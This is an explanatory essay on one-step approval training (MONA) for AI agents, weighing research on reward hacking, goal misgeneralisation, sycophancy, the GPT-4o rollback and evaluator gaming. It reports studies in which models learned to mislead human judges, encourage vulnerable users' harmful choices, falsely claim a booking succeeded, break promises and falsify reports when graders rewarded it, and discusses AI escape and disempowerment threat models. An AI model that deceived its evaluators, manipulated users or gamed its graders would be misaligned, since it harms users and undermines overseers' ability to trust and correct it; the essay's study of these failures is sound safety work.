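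An agent can sacrifice later value without planning far ahead. In Stein's model, managers borrow from next year's earnings because they will sell some of their shares at today's price. The shares they keep limit how much they borrow. If they sell half their shares instead of a fifth, and the other numbers in the earlier example stay the same, they keep borrowing until one more dollar today costs $7.70 next year, up from $2.75. As the fraction they sell approaches 100%, the limit disappears. An agent with no interest in the future would therefore sacrifice more later value than a manager, unless the evaluator could see what it was giving up.

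### A worker who expects the world to end

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people misunderstand this kind of training when they compare it to managing an employee who doesn't care about the project. He asks readers to imagine a worker who, while writing an email, sincerely believes that the world will end just before they press Send. The worker expects to meet their boss at the gates of heaven, where the boss will read the email, judge whether sending it would have seemed right for the project, and send the worker to heaven or hell. The worker notices that the world hasn't ended, but starts the next email just as certain that this time it will.

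This worker acts as if emails have no consequences, not even being read. A consequence matters to the worker only if the boss foresees it and has an opinion about it. Byrnes points out that no human employee is like this. Even lazy and corrupt employees care that they will see their boss next week or have a performance review in two months.

The worker illustrates the one-step formula well, since the formula gives an action no credit for anything after its own score. Such a worker would never do a favour in spring to get a better review in winter. But the worker would make each email look as good as possible when it is scored, and Byrnes accepts that training would make a model skilled at this.

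In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar system, which cares only about the reward for its next proposal. He suggests it may be best to think of this system as "a succession of distinct agents" rather than one lasting agent.

If that is right, a better human comparison might be a series of people who each hold an office for a day. A commenter on MONA pointed its designers to an economic model in which each generation maximises only its own welfare. Each generation can foresee what later ones will do and may want to constrain them. It can also end up in a prisoner's dilemma with its successors. MONA's designers agreed that this model and MONA seem related. They hope for little conflict between steps because the evaluator is supposed to reward actions that help later, but they think conflict could arise if the evaluator is bad enough.

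### The same evaluator, and what the evaluator can see

Managers who expect to face the same evaluator again can build up goodwill and learn that person's tastes. One-step training doesn't reward building goodwill, but it does adapt a model to its evaluator's tastes. Over thousands of emails, training reinforces whatever the project lead scores highly, including phrases that appeal only to that lead. This happens even if the model has no memory of past evaluations and no expectation of future ones.

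Developers could therefore probably reduce tricks that work on only one person by changing evaluators during training. Hiding the evaluator's identity from the Chinese graduates helped for a similar reason. The graduates changed their plans in response, though, whereas a model would change because different emails scored well.

A more important difference is the evidence evaluators use. Stein's investors also make forecasts, but they base them on reported earnings and can't see how managers produced those earnings. The project lead reads the proposed email. Suppose the assistant offers to give up the warranty on a part for a lower price. An investor would see only the lower cost, but the lead can see the lost warranty and mark the email down years before any part fails.

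So when an action is easy to understand, approval should discourage the kind of cost-cutting that quarterly profits encourage. But if the email leaves out the warranty, the lead is in the same position as the investor. Ngo adds that an evaluator who predicts a model's plans in enough detail may also be swayed by their contents.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that relying on the evaluator's foresight makes a model's behaviour more predictable, because training rewards only plans whose value a person could see in advance.

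### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Byrnes's worker has a strange belief about the world, but nothing in the one-step formula gives a model that belief. The formula determines which actions training reinforces, but it doesn't determine how the model thinks when it chooses them.

Ngo argued in 2020 that if planning helps a model trained by ordinary RL, it can also help one trained one step at a time. Suppose an evaluator could score every action by its true long-run value, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. A model trained one step at a time on these scores would do best by taking the same actions as a model trained by ordinary RL on the underlying rewards. Both would benefit from working out where those actions lead.

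He also showed that any one-step approval score $M$ can be turned into a reward $R$ for ordinary RL that leads to the same best behaviour:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The formula takes the approval for the present action and subtracts the highest approval available at the next step.

In the supplier project, asking to receive all the progress reports scored 6 and led to a later 9, while a plain request for a quote scored 7 and led to a later 7. Suppose that these later scores are the best available, that the project ends there and that $\gamma$ is 1. The results are then:

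| First email | Sum of the original scores | Sum of the converted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute the reports | 6 + 9 = 15 | (6 − 9) + 9 = 6 |
| Ask for a quote | 7 + 7 = 14 | (7 − 7) + 7 = 7 |

Ordinary RL favours rerouting the reports under the original scores, but under the converted rewards it favours the plain request, as one-step training does. Training with a long horizon can therefore produce the behaviour that a short horizon was meant to produce, and the length of the horizon doesn't by itself determine what kind of thinker the model becomes.

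This doesn't conflict with MONA's experiments, in which ordinary RL added up the original scores, as in the middle column. Ngo's conversion changes the rewards to cancel the benefit of a better-scoring later step. Developers who know the approval scores well enough to do this have little reason to. Rohin Shah, who later helped design MONA, similarly replied to Ngo that one-step approval already provides a measure of how good each action is, and converting it back into rewards only means the model has to learn that again.

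Shah agreed with Ngo that training a model one step at a time does not necessarily make it think that way, but said that one-step thinking was never the method's main benefit. He argued that the method helps because small mistakes in approval are unlikely to encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small mistakes in an ordinary reward can. For example, a capable agent rewarded for collecting berries can gain by first acquiring power and resources, which help with collecting almost anything. But an evaluator who sees the agent trying to take over the world to get more berries will disapprove.

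Ngo replied that an evaluator who can spot such behaviour can penalise it equally well with an ordinary reward. Shah thought people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards. They did not resolve the disagreement. MONA's later experiments support Shah on one point, because one-step training avoided hacks that occurred under ordinary RL with the same evaluator scores. But the models in those experiments had little opportunity to show long-range aims of their own, so the results provide very little evidence about how such models think.

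Krueger and colleagues' 2020 experiments showed that a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior. Their simple learners couldn't plan, and the training procedure caused the far-sighted behavior. A language model could develop such behavior in a different way.

### Aims that training didn't intend

That route is goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes argues that a capable model trained this way will probably develop preferences about the future. To predict its score, the model has to predict what the evaluator expects to happen. The evaluator's expectations are correlated with what will actually happen, so the model's own forecasts will tend to correlate with high scores. Byrnes expects the model to come to want some of the outcomes it forecasts.

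Byrnes concedes that training would correct such a preference if it ever led the model to accept a lower score now for a later benefit. But a model that wants the project to succeed, or wants the lead to trust it, will usually write the same emails as a model that wants only a high score on the current email. When training rewards those emails, it also strengthens the longer-term preference.

The difference may show only in a new situation, such as when the assistant gets authority to sign contracts that nobody checks. Byrnes worries that a capable enough model could then do something irreversible before further training could correct it.

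Byrnes's argument depends on how much thinking the model does at each step. A model that brainstorms for an hour before proposing an email practices planning, devising its own strategies and predicting how the evaluator will react. Training rewards this whenever it leads to a better email. He is less concerned about a model that thinks very little, but doubts that it could do much useful work. He is writing about a future AI that learns somewhat like the human brain, and says the argument may not apply to language models.

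Karnofsky is more optimistic. He agrees that the problem could still arise, but thinks it is noticeably less likely than trouble from training that rewards a model for bringing about unintended outcomes. Neither of them had experimental evidence.

Language models may also have long-range habits before this kind of training starts. They learn from text by people who plan, remember favours and worry about their next review. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model can learn to plan by imitating such text, even if it wasn't built to plan. Developers also add long-range concerns deliberately. Carlsmith gives the example of a chatbot that learns from ratings of short conversations to refuse to help build a bomb. Its developers want it to refuse even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years.

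Managers' aims also come from outside their pay schemes. The big difference is that training changes the model itself, whereas a bonus scheme leaves the manager's character mostly unchanged. A manager who wants a promotion will still want it after a year of bonuses that ignore promotion. A model's tendency to seek the lead's trust has to survive thousands of adjustments, though it will if it never lowers the model's score.

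The MONA paper acknowledges that its method gives no guarantee here. A model might reason about its goals and how it works, then choose a single action that commits its later selves to a course that suits those goals. One-step training doesn't reward this, but the kind of model it favours for other reasons might also think it a good idea. The paper doesn't treat this outcome as inevitable, and it attributes the concern largely to discussions such as Ngo's.

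### Which habits training spreads

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe more exactly how an unrewarded aim could survive or spread. The equation relates the spread of a trait to how closely the trait is associated with reproductive success. In model training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

The first test used a very simple policy with a fixed list of actions. Reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. Actions could also have a trait that didn't affect reward but could be more or less common among good actions. During training, the trait became more common if it was associated with high quality and rarer if it was associated with poor quality. A trait that no action had could not spread.

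*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for predicting how behaviours change during reinforcement learning from how common they are beforehand:

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot p\cdot\bar{A}$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is how much a behaviour's weight in the model grows (on a logarithmic scale) with each batch of training, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. $p$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and $\bar{A}$ is how much better than average those attempts score.

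Suppose a concern for keeping the lead's trust influences 10% of the assistant's emails, and these score 0.2 above average, for a product of 0.02. A cleverer trick that appears in 1% of emails and scores 0.5 above average gives 0.005, so at first the concern for trust grows four times as fast. Under one-step training, $\bar{A}$ includes only the score for the present email, but a long-range aim can still spread if it also makes that email score higher.

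The training rule neither strengthens nor weakens a long-range aim that has no effect on the score, and it weakens one that lowers the score. One-step approval therefore selects against long-range aims only when they lower the next score, not because they are long-range.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

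One-step approval doesn't remove this pressure. An assistant that learns to write emails, test programs and summarise loan applications can do all three by working out what the evaluator wants to see, so it will probably learn to think about its evaluator. That doesn't imply it will care about the evaluator's opinion next week. A model that wants a high score now and one that wants high scores in general would write the same emails in most of training.

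Tests on real models have produced mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

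The null result suggests that the effect isn't universal, though it comes from one course project and doesn't cancel the o3 finding. Both tests used models that learned from checked results, and the researchers who ran the o3 test suspect that such outcome-based training is the main cause. One-step approval might weaken the effect by removing outcomes from the reward, or strengthen it by making the reward depend only on the evaluator's opinion.

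Aims other than pleasing the grader could also do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes grader-pleasing as one of a family of such aims, and presents it as far from certain that any of them will arise. Predicting which aim a model will pursue in unfamiliar situations is harder still. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 new environments. They started from the observation that nobody has a principled account of how such agents' training history shapes their behavior in new environments.

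### Which findings carry over

The research on firms and offices divides according to what a model would have to be like:

| What people do | What a model would need in order to do the same |
|---|---|
| Cut spending whose later benefits investors can't see | An evaluator who can't see what the action gives up |
| Tell the boss what the boss already thinks | Some way of knowing or guessing the evaluator's opinion |
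| Switch to another trick when one becomes riskier | Another trick that raises the score for the same step |
| Spend a year pleasing the supervisor who will review them | A step long enough to contain both the favours and the review, or aims that reach across steps |
| Lower expectations now to beat them next quarter | Aims that reach across steps |
| Build a reputation for the sake of later pay | Aims that reach across steps |

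The findings in the first three rows don't depend on concern for the future, so they apply even to Byrnes's worker. Prendergast's yes-man, for example, gains from a single report. These findings deserve the most weight for a model that learns from one-step approval, and they all concern what the evaluator can see and check at the time.

The other findings carry over only if the model has picked up longer aims from its earlier training or through goal misgeneralisation. Even then, it only partly resembles a manager while training continues. A manager can accept looking slightly worse today to get a better review next year. A model that does this gets a lower score, and training makes the behaviour rarer. Its attempts to win over the evaluator would mostly have to be ones that don't lower its current score, such as a friendly tone that also happens to score well.

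Developers no longer correct the model in this way once they stop training it and deploy it. A model with longer-term aims could then accept a worse email today to gain more trust next month, as an ambitious employee might. The comparison with managers therefore depends a good deal on whether evaluators keep scoring the model's steps, and training it on those scores, after deployment.

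## Gaming the evaluator within a single step

The human habits that carry over most easily to a model all fit within one judged step, and chatbot developers have been testing that case at large scale for years. Chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare single replies, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the chatbot trains on that model's scores. RLHF is a form of short-horizon approval, although its raters don't have to consider the long run, which MONA's evaluator is meant to do.

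One well-known result is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues give it as an example of what MONA cannot fix, since a reply that endorses a user's mistaken belief earns a high score in a single action. It is less clear how much sycophancy RLHF causes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that models may also pick it up from their pretraining text. The trial also lacks a matching group of chatbots trained over whole conversations with the same raters, so it can show how much gaming remains under a one-step horizon, but not whether the short horizon adds any.

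### Errors that training can find

Evaluators' random mistakes do little lasting harm. If a tired rater scores a bad reply above a good one, other raters will err the other way, and the good reply will still come out ahead over thousands of ratings. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out, however many ratings are collected. Suppose raters who can't check a fact always add two points for a confident tone. A cautious, correct reply that deserves a 7 gets a 7, while a confident, wrong one that deserves a 6 gets an 8. Training uses only the score, so it reinforces the confident reply whenever the model produces one.

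Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this makes a model worse. They studied automatic checkers that accept every correct answer and also some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ is the share of those that are wrong, then the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. It falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The dots stand for rates of change during training. The left side is what the model loses as wrong answers make up a larger share of accepted answers, and the right side is what it gains as the checker accepts more answers overall. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 30% to 50%, accepted correct answers fall from 42% to 40% of all answers, even though the reward rises by a third.

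The outcome depends a good deal on where the model starts. In one simulation, correctness rose when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the outset, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong. Wrong answers that are already common get more of the reward, so they become more common.

The researchers also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and earlier ones wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that a model can earn almost full reward while getting nearly every answer wrong. The figures don't predict what happens elsewhere, because the researchers planted the misleading hints and had first taught the model to follow them some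 of the time.

The researchers remedied this by auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers against the truth and using what they learned to steer training away from the errors, and correctness reached 95.2%. They also proved that without such outside information, no monitor can tell from the training record whether the checker is accepting errors. An evaluator's own scores are therefore a poor test of the evaluator, as they were for the Chinese state employees. An auditor can review the same step more slowly and with better information, which is still approval, or wait for the step's results, which makes training depend on outcomes again.

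### More convincing but no more correct

A rule that checks two digits is easy to fool, and in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are too. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 experienced readers who judged the story answers had three minutes for each. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own tests.

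The story model learned from one of two reward models, which imitated either judgements of similar answers or the preferences of users of a public chatbot-comparison site. The researchers rewarded the program model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Training reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
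|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. The story model got better at inventing evidence that sounded relevant. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

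The story results are now much weaker evidence than they first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the findings. Training had cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 482, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward models were given none of the story. In repeat runs, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argue for it. With full stories, a newer model and some reasoning before each answer, reward and accuracy rose together.

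Wen replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated people with no time to read it. The critics did not repeat the human judging or run a corrected version of the programming task. About 30% of that task's problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if the flaws accounted for most of the effect there.

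The programming result therefore deserves more weight than the two story results, which are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The story results still fairly represent an evaluator who scores arguments without being able to check them. Only persuasion earns reward from such an evaluator, and the model learned to persuade.

### Two users in a hundred

A model usually knows little about its paid raters, but users reveal things about themselves as they talk. Companies would like to train on users' feedback, which is free. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns.

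In the one-turn therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the reply. When all users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to provide it within a few rounds. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward such encouragement, and gave those users descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

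Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original model, because the benchmarks include few prompts from users like those it had learned to target. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training, up to three-quarters of the data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the manipulation.

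In another setting the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This filtering relocated the manipulation without any change of horizon. The model stopped lying about the booking and began talking people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

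The researchers simulated the users and designed them to be exploitable, so the study provides little evidence about how many real people reward bad advice. It also doesn't settle whether short horizons make manipulation worse. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with runs of one or two, but training was unstable, which the researchers attribute to their method. The study does show that a one-step horizon offers no protection when a model can identify and please a susceptible judge in a single reply. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit, because a model with no information about its rater can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

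### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had much the same problem with a real product. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering. The model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI at first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but none of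 the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive evaluation and trial results.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its explanation is an informed judgement, not an experimental result. The episode is also better evidence about the choice of evaluator than about the length of the horizon. Users clicked on what pleased them at that moment, whereas under MONA the evaluator is supposed to consider how a reply will affect someone next month. Such an evaluator might well have marked the flattery down. Showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a reply is another way to get some of that foresight.

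Ordinary users are badly placed to judge flattering replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

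### A model with a picture of its grader

Some recent models seem to reason about who is scoring them, rather than only repeating whatever scored well. The test of o3 checkpoints described earlier is the clearest measurement of this so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped.

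Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, gives the results:

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
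| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was less honest than the earlier one under one belief and more honest under the other. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. The checkpoints had learned mainly from checked results rather than approval. The rise was weaker on some coding tests than on others.

A model that closely follows its grader's preferences will behave well if the grader prefers good behaviour and can recognise it. But the model may have no other reason to be honest, and an evaluator can't tell this from its scores as long as the grader rewards honesty. Training against a bad habit may then teach the model only which situations penalise that habit.

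### Scoring the reasoning

One possible safeguard is to score how a model reaches its answer as well as the answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to models that compare two replies, write a critique of them and say which is better. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can be right by luck. Even for strong models, a quarter to a third of the correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The researchers therefore added a reward when the critique made the same main points as one written by a person.

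In long training runs, the reward for critiques climbed to implausible levels while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The model had learned to repeat the same critique, and its responses became extremely long. The researchers dealt with this by telling the scoring model to look for repetition first. An earlier score had counted how many of the person's points the model mentioned, and the model had learned to make too many points.

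This experiment shows that a model can also exploit a score for good reasoning. It does not test MONA's separate steps, because the critique and the verdict belong to a single response. With the repetition under control, adding the score still raised average accuracy across seven tests from 61.6% to 64.8%. The researchers also rewarded a critique only when the verdict was correct, and accuracy dropped when they removed this condition. An evaluator who relied on approval alone would not have this check.

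### Useless work, or something worse?

Karnofsky accepts that an AI trained this way learns to propose steps that look better than they are, but he doesn't think this habit leads to humans losing control of the AI. An assistant that oversells its emails wastes a company's time and money, but it gains nothing from taking over the company's computers. Farquhar and colleagues likewise consider single-step hacking the easier problem.

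Byrnes largely agrees but expects the problem to grow. Evaluators want to know why the assistant recommends a step, so training will favour proposals with explanations. He thinks these explanations will gradually become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally plain disinformation wherever the evaluator can't check. He still considers this much less bad than an AI that talks its evaluators into helping it escape. He also worries that a model that becomes expert at predicting and swaying evaluators could use that skill to pursue other goals, if it ever acquires any.

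There is some evidence for the drift. The model that Wen and colleagues trained to write programs made its mistakes harder to find, and the booking assistant switched from a lie that users would soon discover to a nudge they might never notice. There is less evidence that the skill spreads to other purposes. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one setting often carried over to others, but those other settings also rewarded pleasing a user.

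Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* disputes the reassuring view more directly. It argues that a motive to score well, which looks petty in today's models, could lead to human disempowerment in more capable ones, though it calls the analysis speculative. The risk depends largely on whether a model pursues a high score only for the present step or high scores in general. Power that arrives later is of little use for the first goal, but the second gives the model a reason to secure its future scores.

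A simpler objection is that "useless work" is a fair description of a proposal that somebody else will act on or reject, but not of a chatbot's reply telling a recovering addict to have one more dose. That reply does damage as soon as the person follows it. The result of the therapy experiment was much worse than useless, even though the experiment involved only one step and no plan for power.

### How large a step can be

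Single-step gaming is therefore tolerable only if no single step can do unacceptable harm. The company can tolerate a few oversold emails if the worst the supplier assistant can do in one email is annoy a supplier. But if one email can commit the company to a $2 million contract, one successful deception is enough to do unacceptable harm, and the short horizon gives no protection because the deception doesn't need earlier steps to set it up.

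A step's length and its power are separate. A one-line instruction to a bank is very powerful, while a forty-page market survey is fairly harmless. Length mostly affects how well the evaluator can judge a step. Farquhar and colleagues consider very long or consequential single steps very hard to evaluate. The rule is about power, which determines how much harm a wrong judgement can do.

A step also includes everything the model does between one score and the next. Byrnes stresses that in Karnofsky's version the AI must have no live internet access and nobody to talk to while it thinks, though it can read a stored copy of the web. Suppose the assistant spends an hour preparing an email and can message suppliers during that hour. Those messages are part of the step, and training will reinforce any that produce a better-looking email, including threats and false promises that the lead never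 sees.

Developers can't rely on the evaluator to enforce the limit, because the model learns to fool the evaluator. In the scheme Byrnes describes, people also examine only a small share of the proposals, and the rest go ahead automatically. Setting the limit through permissions would be safer, because a persuasive explanation has no effect on them. For example, developers could give the model an email account that can't sign contracts and a payment system that rejects anything above $500.

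Smaller steps can also help the evaluator. The students in Wen and colleagues' study had to judge whole programs, and the trained model wrote tangled ones they could not follow. If the model had submitted one short function at a time, and a reviewer had scored each before it wrote the next, tangled code would probably have lowered its score. Nobody has tested this, and a model could still hide an error in how the functions fit together.

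For a chatbot that gives personal advice, dividing the work further doesn't help, because a reply is already the smallest natural unit and a single sentence can be unacceptable. Safety has to come from the evaluator, for instance trained raters who score the chatbot's conversations with vulnerable people and know which answers do harm.

Small steps can also add up, as when forty approved payments of $500 come to $20,000. One-step training gives the assistant no reason to plan the series, but if the lead consistently overrates payments that come with a cheerful explanation, training will reinforce each one. The company would need a limit on the total as well as on each payment.

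## What short-horizon approval costs in capability

Short steps and careful evaluation lower the agent's measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent to earn less of it than an ordinary RL agent "almost by definition", since only ordinary RL maximises total reward. True performance, or how well the agent does what its designers wanted, may also fall. The evaluator also has more work to do, because someone has to judge each step's prospects.

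Lower measured reward is not a loss in itself. In the coding task, MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs. In the supplier project, the assistant could earn an extra point by rerouting the progress reports, but the company is no worse off if the assistant forgoes it.

AI safety researchers call a drop in true performance a "capability cost" or "alignment tax". Developers can often reduce it by paying for more of the evaluator's time. A project lead who spends an hour on each email will approve better emails than one who spends a minute.

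### How well one-step training can do in theory

Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training doesn't have to make an agent weak. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward that an expert would go on to collect afterwards. MONA then chooses

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s)=\arg\max_{a}\left(r^I(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{expert}}(s')\right]\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$, and $V_{\text{expert}}(s')$ is the reward the expert would collect from there on. MONA compares every available action and takes the best one, rather than copying the expert's choice as an imitator would, so on average it earns at least as much as the expert.

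For example, an expert buyer might always start by asking for a quote and save $7,000. If the same buyer would save $9,000 after starting with a factory visit, MONA reinforces the visit, even though the buyer would not have chosen it.

If the approval instead reflects the reward the best possible policy would collect, MONA finds that policy and gives up no reward. But this result concerns the reward as the designers specified it, including any flaws. If the best policy under a flawed reward is a hack, an agent trained on approval calculated from that policy learns the hack one step at a time. In the camera game, the researchers avoided this by calculating approval from an agent that played as intended.

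Both results also assume that the evaluator knows the long-run value of every action. How much capability is lost depends on how far real evaluators fall short of that.

### What the evaluator can't know

Some good strategies look bad to every evaluator beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing AlphaGo's move 37, which top Go players first took for a blunder. Ngo estimated that training AlphaGo on approval would have delayed it by years or decades, because the evaluators would first have had to understand the advantages of each move.

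An agent trained with MONA can still propose a plan that nobody had thought of, provided that it can explain why the plan would work. It can also carry out familiar plans faster than people can, or on a larger scale. But it loses good strategies that people still can't understand after an explanation.

Evaluators may also lack context. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question could be excellent, but an evaluator who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The agent learns to propose whatever scores highest, so the evaluator would have to score the useful question above thousands of similar ones that also look reasonable. Byrnes doubts that anyone could do this without redoing much of the project, and he expects the project to go worse than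 if the evaluator had run it.

That conclusion seems too strong for language models. If a thousand questions get similar scores, training doesn't push the model towards the useless ones, and a model that already tends to ask sensible questions can keep asking them. Byrnes's argument applies better to the kind of AI he has in mind, which learns most of what it knows through reinforcement.

The value of gathering information is especially hard for an evaluator to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI trying to develop cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance, proposes buying a laser-safety standard for $225 because it isn't sure how to calculate a legal limit. The purchase makes sense only if the AI is unsure, which the evaluator cannot see. The AI may already know the answer and claim to be unsure because such proposals score well.

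The evaluator can ask whether they would be unsure themselves, but they and the AI may know different things. Training therefore favours purchases that look informative to the evaluator over those that fill gaps in the AI's knowledge. Byrnes thinks researchers could solve this if they could read an AI's uncertainty directly from its internal workings.

Ngo objected more generally that the evaluator has to predict outcomes that the developer could observe under ordinary training. Suppose nobody can tell whether an email to a supplier is good. Under ordinary RL, the developer can wait and reward the agent when a helpful reply arrives, and training passes the credit back to the email. One-step approval requires someone to rate the email before the reply arrives. Ngo pointed out that it is likewise easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone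 has tried it.

The disadvantage is smaller for very long projects. Nobody can wait thirty years to reward a plan, so ordinary RL would also have to rely on predictions.

Ngo considered a compromise in which the evaluator watches the whole episode and then scores each action separately. This makes judging easier, but it lets outcomes affect the scores again, and Ngo accepts that it leaves more room for manipulation. If the early emails lead the evaluator to admire the final result, those emails all get higher scores.

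### Cheaper and better approval

One reply to these objections is that judging a plan is usually easier than devising it and carrying it out. Farquhar and colleagues describe a strict form of approval, in which the evaluator asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful the action would be if the agent carried on. Under this looser form, a project lead who speaks no Mandarin can still approve a plan to negotiate in Mandarin. The looser form helps when the evaluator lacks a skill, but not when, as with the bolts, they don't know the facts that make a proposal worthwhile.

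An AI evaluator could supply some of those facts, because it can read the full record of a project before it scores a step. Evaluation during training can also take much longer than a user of the finished agent would wait. Shah has in mind a slow but powerful evaluator, made up of people and AI models, that trains a faster agent. The agent could then outperform people without outperforming its evaluator.

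Such evaluators can require a lot of work. A commenter on MONA sketched a scheme in which three AI models discuss every small action taken by a computer-using agent. If an action is 10 tokens long and the discussion runs to 10,000, evaluation takes 1,000 times as much text as acting. Shah suggested much larger steps, each with perhaps 100 such actions, which would reduce the ratio to 10. He also thought that weak agents wouldn't need the discussion. But larger steps also leave more room for hacking, so they may reduce safety.

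The agent can also see the result of its last step before it chooses the next. In Shah's example, an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu because a careless evaluator approved the click. The next screen shows the mistake, and the evaluator approves going back. He expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

For computer tasks, Shah would also let the evaluator see the screen that appears right after a click before scoring the click. This is a small amount of outcome-based feedback, which he considers mostly safe. The evaluator could then catch a wrong click, but not a poor choice of supplier that causes trouble months later.

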